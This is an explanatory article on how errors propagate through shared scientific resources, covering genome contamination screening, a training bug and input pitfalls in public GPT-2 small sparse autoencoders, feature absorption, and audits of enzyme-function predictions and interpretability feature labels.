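Other papers used the data without downloading it from the original study. Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues used microbe data from cBioPortal, a public website for cancer data, to study mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. Their paper is not among the 12, and a search for direct downloads of the original tables would have missed it. In *Correction* (2025), they warn that some of the microbes they named may be wrong, though they think their overall conclusions may still hold. They had tried to screen out contaminants by checking their list against supplementary material from the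 2020 study, but that check was unlikely to reveal an error in the study itself.

Papers without a notice may never have been reanalysed, though using the data doesn't make all their conclusions wrong. One of the 12, by Bentham and colleagues, is mainly about estimating the number of immune cells in a tumour from its DNA, so much of it may not depend on the microbe counts. Finding out which conclusions hold would take a new analysis of each paper. In September 2026, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a review of microbes in bowel cancer by Pourbahrighesmat, Tojjari and colleagues, mentioned only one retraction among the later studies.

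### The clean-up with FCS-GX

Correcting the papers does not remove the contaminated genomes, so the next study can still use them. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster screening program developed by NCBI. FCS-GX compares a new genome with sequences from almost 48,000 species and other groups, usually in less than ten minutes. It ignores every third base in the stretches it compares, because in genes that is often the base that differs between related species. This helps it recognise contaminants whose exact species is not in its database.

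When Astashyn and colleagues screened GenBank in April 2023, they found 36.8 billion bases of suspected contamination, with 2.9 million annotated proteins. That was only 0.16 percent of all the bases, and half of the suspected contamination was in 161 genomes. The percentage had stayed about the same since 2017 while the database grew rapidly, as one would expect if most contamination enters with new samples rather than by copying. In one case, they traced 10 million bases of maize DNA to cornstarch that someone had used as an absorbent when shipping samples.

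They focused the clean-up on RefSeq, removing 79,593 sequences that carried 30,356 annotated proteins from 124 eukaryote genomes. They also dropped 1,284 bacterial and archaeal genomes. By 2023, contamination in RefSeq's eukaryote genomes was 90 percent below its 2020 peak.

In GenBank, where changes need the submitters' permission, Astashyn and colleagues cleaned only 100 genomes and put a warning on 409 others, each with more than 10 million contaminated bases. Since a small number of genomes account for half the contamination, persuading a fairly small number of submitters to allow cleaning would make a large difference. NCBI began screening new submissions with FCS-GX in May 2023.

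Contaminated references can cause screening programs to flag genuine DNA as contamination. Conterminator had flagged 22,013 sequences in a 2009 mouse genome because they matched sequences from other species. Some of the matching sequences were contaminated, including a plant sequence that contained mouse DNA, so removing everything flagged would have deleted genuine mouse DNA. Astashyn and colleagues therefore screened their own reference database repeatedly and excluded the contaminants they found.

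### Parasite genomes in 2025

Parasites are especially hard to sequence cleanly because biologists usually collect them from inside another animal. In *ParaRef*, Niemann, Huang and colleagues (2025) screened 831 published parasite genomes with both programs. FCS-GX flagged 430, Conterminator flagged 801, and at least one of them flagged 818. These totals probably include some false alarms, and most of the genomes had little contamination. Only 64 were more than 1 percent contaminated, but the supposed genome of a worm that infects red deer consisted entirely of bacterial DNA.

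Genomes submitted since 2018 have a smaller share of contaminated bases than older ones. But the number of contaminated submissions is still rising in step with the total number of submissions.

Niemann and colleagues removed the flagged sequences to make a cleaner database, also called ParaRef, and tested it on simulated samples of ancient faeces. Contamination caused about 38,000 false matches per sample with the original genomes and about 200 with the cleaned ones.

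They also tested the cleaned database on published data from European pig farms. With the original genomes, 123,000 reads were wrongly attributed to the pork tapeworm because they matched pig DNA in its published genome. Niemann and colleagues had already filtered pig DNA out of the samples, but as in the cancer study, enough host reads remained to produce a false result. With the cleaned database, the tapeworm no longer appeared in the results.

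## A training bug in the public GPT-2 small dictionaries

In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released twelve feature dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a model that many interpretability researchers use for experiments. A reader found a mistake in the training code, and Bloom published a correction the day after the release. The wrong reaction in the DAL3 record, by comparison, lasted twenty years. But Bloom put the correction in the announcement, so people who download the dictionaries or look up their features on Neuronpedia may never see it.

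Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) announced one dictionary for each of the model's twelve layers. The dictionaries cover the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to. Each dictionary has 24,576 features, 32 times the 768 entries in each activation. A Neuronpedia developer soon put about the first 3,000 features of each dictionary on the site. By February 2025, 19 other forum posts had linked to the announcement.

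### Dead features and ghost gradients

A dead feature is one that never activates. Dead features take up space in a dictionary and computing time during training but contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

Dead features arise from the function σ in the encoder. For σ, Bloom's dictionaries use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For each token, the encoder computes a number z for every feature, and ReLU(z) is how strongly the feature is active. Training adjusts the weights by following gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. If z is negative, a small change leaves ReLU(z) at zero, so the gradient is zero too. A feature with a negative z on every token gets no gradient and stays dead. According to *A note on ghost grads*, an unsigned technical note, the sparsity penalty drives features into this state.

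The usual remedy was resampling, which means giving the dead features new weights several times during training. It works, but training has to settle down again after each round. In January 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed an alternative called ghost gradients, which adds an extra term to the loss:

1. Reconstruct the activation as usual and record the error, meaning the part that the reconstruction misses.
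2. Run the dead features on their own, with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error.
4. Measure the squared distance between this output and the error, rescale it to the size of the normal reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The extra term trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones don't. The exponential is essential because its value and slope are positive for every z, even negative ones, so a dead feature gets a gradient again.

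### The extra ReLU

Bloom's code applied ReLU first and the exponential second. The table shows what this does to a dead feature with a z of −2.

| Function | Value at z = −2 | Slope at z = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z), used in normal training | 0 | 0 |
| exp(z), the intended ghost gradient | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| exp(ReLU(z)), Bloom's code | 1 | 0 |

ReLU turns any negative z into zero, and the exponential of zero is 1, so the result was 1 for every dead feature on every token where z was negative. The slope was zero again, so the encoder weights got no training signal. The extra term could still change a dead feature's direction in the decoder, because the output was no longer zero, but that doesn't help a feature that never becomes active.

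The code ran without trouble and the results looked good. Every feature was alive in layers 6 to 11, as were 80 to 86 percent of features in the four earliest layers. Bloom also measured GPT-2 small's prediction loss when a dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations. The loss was between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer, compared with the model's usual loss of about 3.3 (lower is better).

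The numbers were real, but Bloom had attributed them to the wrong cause. The previous week's training run had about 50,000 features, a billion tokens and three rounds of resampling, and took 20 hours. Once ghost gradients seemed to be working, Bloom halved the number of features and cut the training text to 300 million tokens, which reduced the time to three hours. Smaller dictionaries have fewer dead features, and Bloom later wrote that shrinking them had "obscured the buggy implementation". Bloom had also begun to raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training, which also keeps features alive, and had not tested the two changes separately.

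After the reader's report, Bloom ran those separate tests. A correct version of ghost gradients did leave fewer dead features, and Bloom judged the published dictionaries to be "still quite good", which seems fair. About 18,000 of the 295,000 features (6 percent) are dead by the announcement's figures, nearly all in the first four layers. A dead feature is never active, so it can't distort an analysis of the live ones. The bug mostly wasted capacity and misled readers who wanted to know which training methods work.

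### Where the correction reached

The announcement now has two notes at the top. The first, from the day after the release, gives the faulty expression and the correct one. The second, undated, reports the tests. Bloom also added an explanation to the paragraph on ghost gradients and promised to edit the rest. But further down, the post still states that the share of dead features is far lower than anyone could get without ghost gradients, the claim that the tests undermined.

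The post also still calls its reconstruction scores good, although Bloom told a commenter that it should do so only in comparison with earlier results. The commenter had argued that a rise of 0.3 in the prediction loss was substantial, roughly the gap between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters.

Bloom promised to fix the training code shortly, and it later became SAELens. The software security company Safety keeps a copy of the library's changelog, which lists "best practices ghost grads fix" and, later, "fix MSE in ghost grad". The first entry probably records the fix, since it comes soon after the entry that added ghost gradients. But the entries have no dates and none mentions ReLU or the exponential, so someone with an old copy of the code could not tell from the changelog whether that copy had the bug. The maintainers have since removed ghost gradients from the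 library, along with other options that few people used.

The weights appear to be the original ones. In March 2026 their download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, still carried the uncorrected statement that the training used ghost gradients to avoid dead neurons. Bloom also uploaded a second copy, *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, with the comment that loading it "won't require old code". The comment describes a change of file format, and nothing in it suggests retraining. The description file for this second copy was empty in January 2025.

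Neuronpedia uses the second copy. The developer who first uploaded the features had planned to replace them once Bloom could offer improved dictionaries. As of 2026, Neuronpedia's page for feature 5479 of the layer-7 dictionary still links to the reformatted weights. The page lists the training text, the number of features and the activation function, but has no notice about the bug. Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* shows that the site also still hosts the layer-0 dictionary, one of those with the most dead features.

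The missing notice does little harm to most users. It matters more to someone who uses these dictionaries to study why features die or as an example of what ghost gradients achieve. They could start from the download page and reach the wrong conclusion without opening the announcement.

Later papers that use only live features have little reason to repeat the warning. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) took 500 random features from the layer-8 dictionary because it was the only one Chen found with many label scores on Neuronpedia. Chen cites Bloom's announcement when introducing the dictionary but does not mention the bug there. According to the announcement, all the features in layer 8 are alive, so the omission is unlikely to affect the results.

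### Other mistakes with the same method

Researchers could have copied the faulty line along with the rest of Bloom's code. *MATS SAE Training* is another researcher's copy of that code, and its instructions recommend always turning ghost gradients on. The instructions don't mention the bug, so a user would have to read the code to find out whether it contains the faulty line.

There is better evidence that different groups made different mistakes. *A note on ghost grads*, written to clear up several confused versions of the method, describes an error in "a couple of independent implementations", whose programmers had added the decoder's constant term to the output of the dead features. Anthropic's own code had a bug that marked every feature as dead for the first stretch of training, so ghost grads applied to all of them. Anthropic reported in its February 2024 update that the training loss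 got worse when the team removed the bug.

These errors came from different lines of code, but they all involved a complicated recipe, which Anthropic itself called "a little convoluted". They also shared a measure of success that doesn't show whether the recipe was followed, because a dictionary can have few dead features for many reasons.

The method also soon fell out of favor. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ghost gradients did worse than resampling. Multiplying the extra term by the share of dead features made the two methods about equal, but the team saw no strong reason to switch. Anthropic's February update had already reported little difference on larger models. In March, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier improvements no longer helped after other changes and bug fixes. Its January and February posts now refer readers to the March update for its changed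 view of ghost gradients. A later training recipe on its Transformer Circuits Thread omits ghost gradients because fewer than 1 percent of features end up dead without them.

### Running the dictionaries on the wrong input

A dictionary with no bugs can still give wrong results if a user prepares the text differently from the person who trained it. For GPT-2 small, the main risk involves the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special marker that software can put in front of a text.

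In many language models, the first token in a text has extremely large activations, whatever that token is, and later tokens direct much of their attention to it. If the text starts with the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, that token has the large activations and the real words have ordinary ones. If a user leaves out the BOS token, the first real word has the large activations instead. Chen explains that a dictionary trained with the BOS token then treats that word as the outlier. In a text that begins "Paris is the capital", the features active on "Paris" might therefore have more to do with being first than with cities.

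Leaving out the BOS token doesn't produce an error message. Chen noticed the difference when comparing locally computed activations for the layer-8 dictionary with the public ones. The two matched only when the token was present. The page for feature 5479 lists a context size of 128 tokens but not whether the text needs a BOS token.

SAELens adds the marker by default. Its changelog shows that the maintainers made this optional some time after Bloom's release. People who load the weights with their own code don't have that protection. The library's own example notebooks looked for the setting in the wrong place until a fix in October 2025, according to SAELens' *Releases* (2025). The release note does not specify whether the notebooks had produced wrong activations or failed to run.

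The dictionaries' reconstructions also deteriorate sharply on texts longer than 128 tokens, the length Bloom used for training and testing. A commenter who tried to reproduce the announcement's figures for two layers got far worse reconstructions, and first suspected padding, the filler tokens that make short texts equally long. Bloom then suggested that the two programs handled the decoder's constant term differently, but correcting for this helped with only some of the commenter's dictionaries. Another researcher, Logan Riggs, found that the cause was text length. When the commenter used only 128 tokens, the results matched the original figures.

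So both sets of figures were right for the texts they used. The commenter warned that if people run these dictionaries on ordinary text, "things will go off the rails pretty quickly", and suggested reporting results for both short and long texts. The commenter's own dictionaries for Pythia-70M had no such problem, though their training texts were also at most 128 tokens long. This is probably because GPT-2 small learns a separate set of numbers for each position in a text, so a dictionary trained on short texts was not trained on the later positions. Pythia encodes positions in a way that carries over better to longer texts.

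The same exchange revealed a small mistake in Bloom's formula for the share of variation that a dictionary explains. Bloom had not subtracted the average activation first, which can make the share look too high. With the correction, the results for the two layers were very similar.

### Feature absorption

Each of these problems can be fixed by repairing the code, adding the marker or shortening the text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which Bloom co-wrote, describes a defect that comes from the training objective itself, so it affects even dictionaries whose code is correct.

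The defect arises when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so whenever the model represents "short", it may also represent "starts with S". Suppose these correspond to two directions of length 1 at right angles, w for the word and s for the letter. On the token "short", the activation then contains s + w. A dictionary can reproduce this in two ways:

- One feature has the direction s and another has w. Both are active with strength 1, so the total strength is 2.
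- The "short" feature has the combined direction (s + w)/√2. It is active alone with strength √2, or about 1.4, and the "starts with S" feature is silent.

Both reproduce the activation perfectly, but the second uses fewer active features and less total strength, so the sparsity penalty favours it. This produces a feature that is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption" because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

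They first showed absorption in a small artificial example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. After they made one feature occur only with another, the dictionary merged the two directions in one of its features and left a gap in the other. The two unrelated features were unaffected. The researchers also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

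The same thing happens in Google's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a "starts with S" feature and activates on most words starting with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", activates instead. Its direction is about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as feature 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly on this token, so it contributes a similar amount.

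Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by switching off features one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". Switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S. When they first removed only the "starts with S" part of that feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The model had the information that "short" starts with S, but anyone looking for it in feature 6510 would have missed it.

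Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several features. Another Gemma dictionary has one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for those with a small l, and users can find both and combine them. With absorption, the missing cases are arbitrary, and users can't tell from feature 6510 itself that "short" is one of them.

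Better labels don't solve this. A labelling model given excerpts where feature 6510 is active will reasonably write "words starting with S", and none of those excerpts will show the missing word. A feature labelled "deception" could similarly miss one kind of deception that a more specific feature has absorbed. Someone monitoring a model with the general feature alone would get no warning in those cases.

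Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Bloom's dictionaries probably have it too, because they were trained with the same kind of penalty. Changing the size of a dictionary or the number of active features reduced absorption somewhat but did not eliminate it. Among the Gemma dictionaries, those with fewer active features tended to miss more words, and those with more tended to produce more false alarms.

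No Gemma dictionary recognised first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. A user can also find the gaps by looking for texts where the probe detects the concept but the feature does not activate. Training the probe requires labelled examples, which are easy to produce for first letters but much harder for deception.

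## Enzyme predictors and feature explainers trained on shared labels

Researchers also use public label sets to train models, which then label proteins or features that nobody has studied. To test a model, they usually hold back some of the labels and count how often its answers match them. This standard test for classifiers works well if the labels are right, but if many are wrong, a high score shows only that the model agrees with the label set.

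The table compares two models in a hypothetical case where 20 percent of the labels are wrong. One model is always right, and the other reproduces every label, including the wrong ones.

| Model | Correct answers | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Reproduces every label | 80% | 100% |

Wrong labels can teach a model to repeat their errors. When the same errors appear in the test labels, a model that repeats them scores higher than one that gives the right answers. Researchers can find correct answers that were marked wrong by checking where the model and the label disagree. Repeated errors are harder to find because they count as correct.

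### How DeepECtransformer was trained and tested

In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe a neural network that predicts an enzyme's EC number from its amino acid sequence. They randomly split 22.5 million enzymes from the April 2018 release of UniProt, using 80 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for the final test. They kept only EC numbers with at least 100 sequences, which left 2,802. When the network makes no prediction, the program, DeepECtransformer, searches Swiss-Prot for a similar enzyme and copies its EC number.

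On about two million test enzymes, the network's F1 score was 0.96, and that of DIAMOND, a fast similarity search, was 0.73. (F1 combines the share of predictions that match the labels with the share of labels that the program recovers.) The network scored higher because it made predictions for 97 percent of the enzymes, while DIAMOND made them for only 65 percent. DIAMOND's predictions matched the labels slightly more often. The network did worse on rare functions than on common ones, and its score fell to 0.81 when every EC number counted equally, regardless of how many enzymes it had.

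These scores mostly measure how well the network reproduces the output of annotation pipelines. Swiss-Prot had only 226,325 enzymes with an EC number, so about 99 percent of the 22.5 million must have come from TrEMBL, where software assigns the labels.

A random split also puts close relatives in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier. Kim and colleagues removed duplicate sequences, and they report that the network improved on older methods for enzymes with little similarity to the training data. This partly addresses the concern about close relatives, but not the concern about the labels. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* examines a related task, predicting which molecules an enzyme acts on. It shows that four models trained on a popular dataset did no better than simple statistical baselines once similar items could no longer appear in both the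 training and test sets. Overlap in the molecules mattered more there than overlap in the enzymes, so the result doesn't carry over directly to DeepECtransformer.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Kim and colleagues checked their network in the laboratory as well as by its test score. UniProt listed P93052, an enzyme from a green alga, as a lactate dehydrogenase, but the network predicted malate dehydrogenase. They produced the enzyme and found that the network was right. A model can thus correct an error in the database it was trained on. Ayres and colleagues similarly used HiFi-NN to find wrong labels in BRENDA.

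They then turned to *E. coli*, a heavily studied bacterium in which about 30 percent of the genes are still not fully characterised. DeepECtransformer predicted EC numbers for 464 of 1,569 incompletely characterised proteins. Kim and colleagues took the predictions that neither their older program nor UniProt had made, selected the proteins likely to dissolve in water, and picked three at random, one from each of three broad enzyme classes. The table shows the activity they measured in purified protein, next to published values for a known enzyme with the same function from another bacterium.

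| Protein | Predicted function | Network's score | Activity (units per mg) | Known enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YgfF | Glucose 1-dehydrogenase | 0.63 | 306 | 206 |
| YciO | L-threonylcarbamoyladenylate synthase | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.006 to 0.011 |
| YjdM | Phosphonoacetate hydrolase | 0.61 | 140 | 60 |

All three proteins had the activity the network predicted, and all were more active than the comparison enzyme. For YgfF and YjdM, the most similar sequence in the training data had a different EC number, so the network had not simply copied that number. For YciO, the most similar sequence already had the predicted EC number.

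This was a reasonable case for the method, though three proteins are too few to establish an error rate for 464. Most papers on enzyme prediction include no experiments, and three successes out of three random picks looked convincing.

### A check of 453 predictions

One of the three was YciO, a protein that the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied more than ten years earlier. Thomas (2025) recounts in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that de Crécy-Lagard recognised the prediction as wrong, which led her and her co-authors to examine the others. If the random draw had not included YciO, the rest of the list might have gone unchecked for much longer.

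In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025), de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues compared 453 of the predictions with the proteins' UniProt entries from August 2024. For the 290 predictions they could not confirm from UniProt, they searched the literature and several other databases.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
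| Correct, but less specific than UniProt's annotation | 27 |
| Correct and not in UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong, in a family of similar proteins with different functions | 42 |
| Wrong on other published evidence | 77 |
| Wrong, one of many repeats of the same EC number | 126 |

They counted 166 predictions (37 percent) as correct and 245 (54 percent) as wrong. Only three of the correct ones contained information that was not in UniProt.

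Of the 136 functions that UniProt already listed, 121 had exactly the same EC number there as the network predicted. For 87 percent of those, or about 105 proteins, the number was already in the UniProt version that supplied the training data. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues call this training data contamination, because the network could have been trained on the answer. The overlap was possible because Kim and colleagues had chosen proteins without enough experimental evidence, and such proteins can still have EC numbers that software copied from a related protein.

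That also casts some doubt on the 37 percent. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked predictions thoroughly by hand where the network and UniProt disagreed, but they accepted a prediction as correct if it matched UniProt, without looking for further evidence. Since these proteins are poorly studied, some of the UniProt annotations may be wrong, and the network may have learned the mistakes.

### Paralogs and repeated numbers

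Forty-two of the wrong predictions involved paralogs, genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. One copy often keeps the old function while the other acquires a new one, and the two proteins can stay similar for a very long time. For example, the network predicted that YeiI, a member of a family of sugar kinases, acts on pseudouridine. But *E. coli* has another enzyme for that, PsuK, and bacteria without PsuK cannot live on pseudouridine. If YeiI did the same job, those bacteria should have been able to grow. This kind of evidence is good but not conclusive, since a backup enzyme might be inactive under the conditions of the experiment.

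Annotation pipelines make the same mistake, overprediction, which was the most common error in the families Schnoes and colleagues studied. In most of these cases, the first three parts of the predicted EC number fit and only the last is wrong. UniProt gives YeiI only the partial number EC 2.7.1.-, but the network was trained only on complete EC numbers, so it could not predict a partial one.

Some of the other 77 errors would have been obvious to a biologist. The network labelled YjhQ a mycothiol synthase, but *E. coli* does not make mycothiol and lacks the other genes needed to make it. A network that works from one sequence at a time cannot rule out such answers because it has no information about what else the organism can do.

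The largest group consists of repeats. Twelve proteins received the EC number for histidine kinases, which bacteria use to sense their surroundings. *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases, but none of the twelve resembles a known one. Experiments have confirmed other functions for eight of them, including FepE, which is involved in iron transport. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that when a sequence contains nothing the network can use, it defaults to labels that were common in training. This would fit the earlier finding that the network did better on EC numbers with more training examples.

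The evidence that the repeated numbers are errors is weaker than the evidence for the other errors. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues judged "most" of the repeats to be errors based on the families the proteins belong to, and they don't cite a contradicting experiment for each. Published evidence contradicts 119 of the 453 predictions, or 26 percent. The true share of errors is probably well above that, because the histidine kinase cases look clear, but the 54 percent is less certain than it appears in the table. Many features in a dictionary can also share a label, and it is harder to say how many repeats are too many in that case.

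### The three confirmed proteins again

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also reviewed the three proteins from the laboratory tests and upheld the result for YgfF. An independent classification of its large enzyme family, based on statistical profiles, also puts it among the glucose 1-dehydrogenases.

They rejected YciO's supposed function, which is the first step in making a modified component of transfer RNA, a molecule cells need to build proteins. TsaC is the known *E. coli* enzyme for this step. Earlier experiments had shown that *E. coli* cannot survive without TsaC even when it has YciO, and according to Thomas, producing extra YciO doesn't help. YciO's measured activity was also about 20,000 times lower than TsaC's under similar conditions. Kim and colleagues had compared YciO with a *Bacillus subtilis* enzyme whose published activity was even lower, which made YciO's activity look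 high.

Both groups accept that purified YciO can carry out the reaction, but they disagree about whether this is the protein's function. Enzymes often catalyse side reactions weakly, and a paralog may retain a trace of its ancestor's activity. YciO's real function remains unknown, though De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think it probably works on ribosomal RNA, because it has a positively charged surface that TsaC lacks and its gene often sits next to one encoding a protein that processes ribosomal RNA.

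YjdM's function is still uncertain. It broke down phosphonoacetate in the test tube, but the established enzyme for this reaction belongs to an unrelated family. Earlier work also suggested that *E. coli* doesn't have this activity, and in most other bacteria the gene for YjdM isn't near genes for using such compounds.

No one could have spotted the error from the network's own scores, which were 0.91 for YciO and 0.63 for YgfF, the only one of the three predictions that held up. Kim and colleagues also found that the parts of YciO's sequence the network weighted most heavily matched a known family of L-threonylcarbamoyladenylate synthases. This match cannot distinguish YciO from TsaC, because the two proteins share most of the amino acids in that region, but it seemed to show that the network was using a real functional region.

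De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues tried a different way of measuring which amino acids affected a prediction. For correct predictions, a few positions stood out, often at known functional sites, while for wrong ones all positions had nearly the same effect. These results are averages over groups of proteins, so it is unclear how well the method would identify a single bad prediction, but it might reveal errors that the score did not.

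### Predictions that return to the database

In a 2025 review, *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence*, Kim, Ji and colleagues from the group that developed DeepECtransformer acknowledge that models trained this way can choose only among the labels in their training data. These models can assign known functions to new proteins but cannot discover a function that no enzyme in the database has. The review repeats DeepECtransformer's original test scores.

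Other groups use the predictions as data. *A Data-Driven Approach to Enhance the Prediction of Bacteria–Metabolite Interactions* (2025), a study of gut bacteria, first ran its own test of DeepECtransformer. The program predicted the first part of the EC number correctly in 81 percent of cases, but all four parts in only 67 percent. The study describes this as strong accuracy and uses the predicted numbers as input for a second model. Measuring the error rate first was good practice, but about a third of the complete EC numbers could be wrong before the second model adds its own errors.

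UniProt publishes labels from a model trained partly on UniProt's own automatic annotations. Google's ProtNLM takes an amino acid sequence and writes a protein name. UniProt (2022) says the model was trained on names from both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, after unsuitable names were removed or standardised. EMBL's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* reports that the model has added over 40 million annotations to UniProt. EMBL-EBI's version of the article specifies that these are for TrEMBL proteins that the usual automatic systems could not annotate.

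Cleaning up names can catch a misspelling like "Putaitve", but not a well-formed name on the wrong protein. If a later version of ProtNLM trained on TrEMBL without excluding the names that earlier versions wrote, it would be learning from ProtNLM's own predictions. Since late 2022, ProtNLM has combined the predictions of many separately trained models, which helps with mistakes that only some of them make, but not with a wrong name that is common in the training data, because all the models will have learned it.

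### An audit of 200 feature labels

Interpretability researchers have begun to train similar models on feature labels. Such an explainer is a language model that writes a label from a feature's direction, without any text on which the feature is active. Researchers therefore don't have to search a large text sample for examples each time they train a new dictionary.

Meng and colleagues built a feature explainer called SAEVerbalizer from Google's Gemma 3 models. They add a feature's direction to the model's activations at one layer while the model processes a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:", then train the later layers to complete the sentence with the feature's label from Neuronpedia. Their largest training sets contain 48,000 features.

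Before training, they checked how good the labels were by drawing 200 random features and reading the texts on which each was most active. The features came from one Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, which has about 262,000 features and covers layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter chat model.

| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the texts | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |
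| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |

A better label writer would not have helped much with the 155 features without a pattern, because there was nothing clear to describe. Some may be faults of the dictionary. Others may have a meaning that the strongest examples don't reveal, such as an effect on the word the model produces next. In either case, a confident label is more specific than the evidence supports.

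Where there was a pattern, 22 of 45 labels were wrong, or 49 percent. With so few labels the uncertainty is large. A standard way to calculate it is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of labels and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p = 22/45 and n = 45, this gives 0.49 ± 0.14, so the audit is compatible with an error rate of about 35 to 63 percent among the coherent features in this dictionary.

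The interval reflects only sampling error within one dictionary and doesn't apply to Neuronpedia as a whole, where models and labelling methods vary. Other layers could be much better or worse. Even within Gemma Scope 2, Meng and colleagues noticed that good labels were more common among low-numbered features. Google trained these dictionaries so that the first features can reconstruct the activations reasonably well without the rest, which may make them easier to interpret. The verdicts also depend on what the readers counted as a coherent pattern, and a second group might have judged differently.

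### Filtering the labels

After this result, Meng and colleagues did not train on the labels as they were. They had another language model, Qwen3-30B, compare each label with the feature's strongest examples in two rounds:

1. With up to 12 examples, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the examples are and how specific the label is, and marks which examples fit the label. A feature passes with at least 3 on both ratings and a fit for three quarters of the examples.
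2. With up to eight examples and stricter instructions, a feature needs at least 4 on both ratings and a fit for seven of eight examples. Features with 5 on both go into a "gold" group for testing.

They read 50 of the surviving pairs themselves and found them generally sound. This is an improvement over using the labels unchecked, and genome annotation would benefit from more such checks.

But the filter also removes the hard cases, leaving only examples with a clear pattern and a specific label, so the explainer gets no practice reporting that a feature has no clear meaning. When it receives a feature like the 155 in the audit, it will probably write a specific label anyway. DeepECtransformer had the same gap because its training data contained only enzymes with complete EC numbers.

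### Agreement with the references

Meng and colleagues tested SAEVerbalizer by comparing its labels with Neuronpedia's for features that had passed the filter but were not in the training set. The best version agreed with 52 percent of the ordinary test labels and 56 percent of the gold ones. For gold features with low numbers, it agreed with 80.5 percent. The same Gemma model without this training never exceeded 2.5 percent, so the training clearly taught it something about what the directions mean.

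As Meng and colleagues state, an explainer can agree with the reference labels and still be wrong. Those labels describe text examples and aren't established facts about the model, so the explainer may inherit their errors. The comparison is also generous, because it counts two labels as agreeing if one is broader than the other or if they are closely associated. "Sport" would probably pass for a feature that responds only to "tight end". A similar rule for enzymes would accept any alcohol dehydrogenase for any other, and most overpredictions would no longer count as errors.

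The same model, Qwen3-30B, chose the references and judged whether the new labels agreed with them. If it tends to miss some kind of mistake, it could let that mistake into both the training data and the test set, then mark the explainer correct for repeating it. Using a different model for the final comparison would be an easy improvement, though the references would still come from Neuronpedia.

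Some differences between the two sets of labels favour the explainer. One feature activates most strongly on the word "forever" in every example. Neuronpedia labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever". Meng and colleagues selected this case for display, so it doesn't show how often the explainer improves on its reference labels.

### Why outputs scored zero

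Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the disagreements more systematically in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They mainly wanted to know whether a model explains its own features better than another model does. They trained several explainers on Neuronpedia labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and tested them on 1,550 other features. GPT-4.1 mini rated how similar each new label was to Neuronpedia's, from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.76 when explaining its own features.

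A baseline that gave each test feature the label of the most similar feature in the training set, which is essentially annotation transfer, scored 0.59. At least by this measure, the trained explainer had therefore learned to do more than copy the nearest label.

A person then examined 100 of the outputs that had scored 0, to find out what had gone wrong.

| Source of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
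| Neuronpedia's label was wrong, noisy or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The judge missed a match | 11% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The explainer was wrong | about 27% |

In one case, a feature responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but Neuronpedia's label is about technical terms in computing. The explainer correctly described phrases that express comparison or contrast, and its description received a score of zero.

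The test therefore understated how good the explainer was, though by how much depends partly on how one counts the rarely active features. Li and colleagues class these as explainer errors too, but excusable ones. If they are included, explainer errors account for about 45 percent of the zeros, roughly the same share as problems with the reference labels. The team was also grading its own model, and deciding whether a label is "ambiguous" leaves some room for judgement.

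The 43.5 percent comes from the worst disagreements, where bad labels are bound to be overrepresented, so it is not an error rate for Neuronpedia's labels. It also can't be compared with the 49 percent from the Gemma audit, which started from a random sample of a different dictionary.

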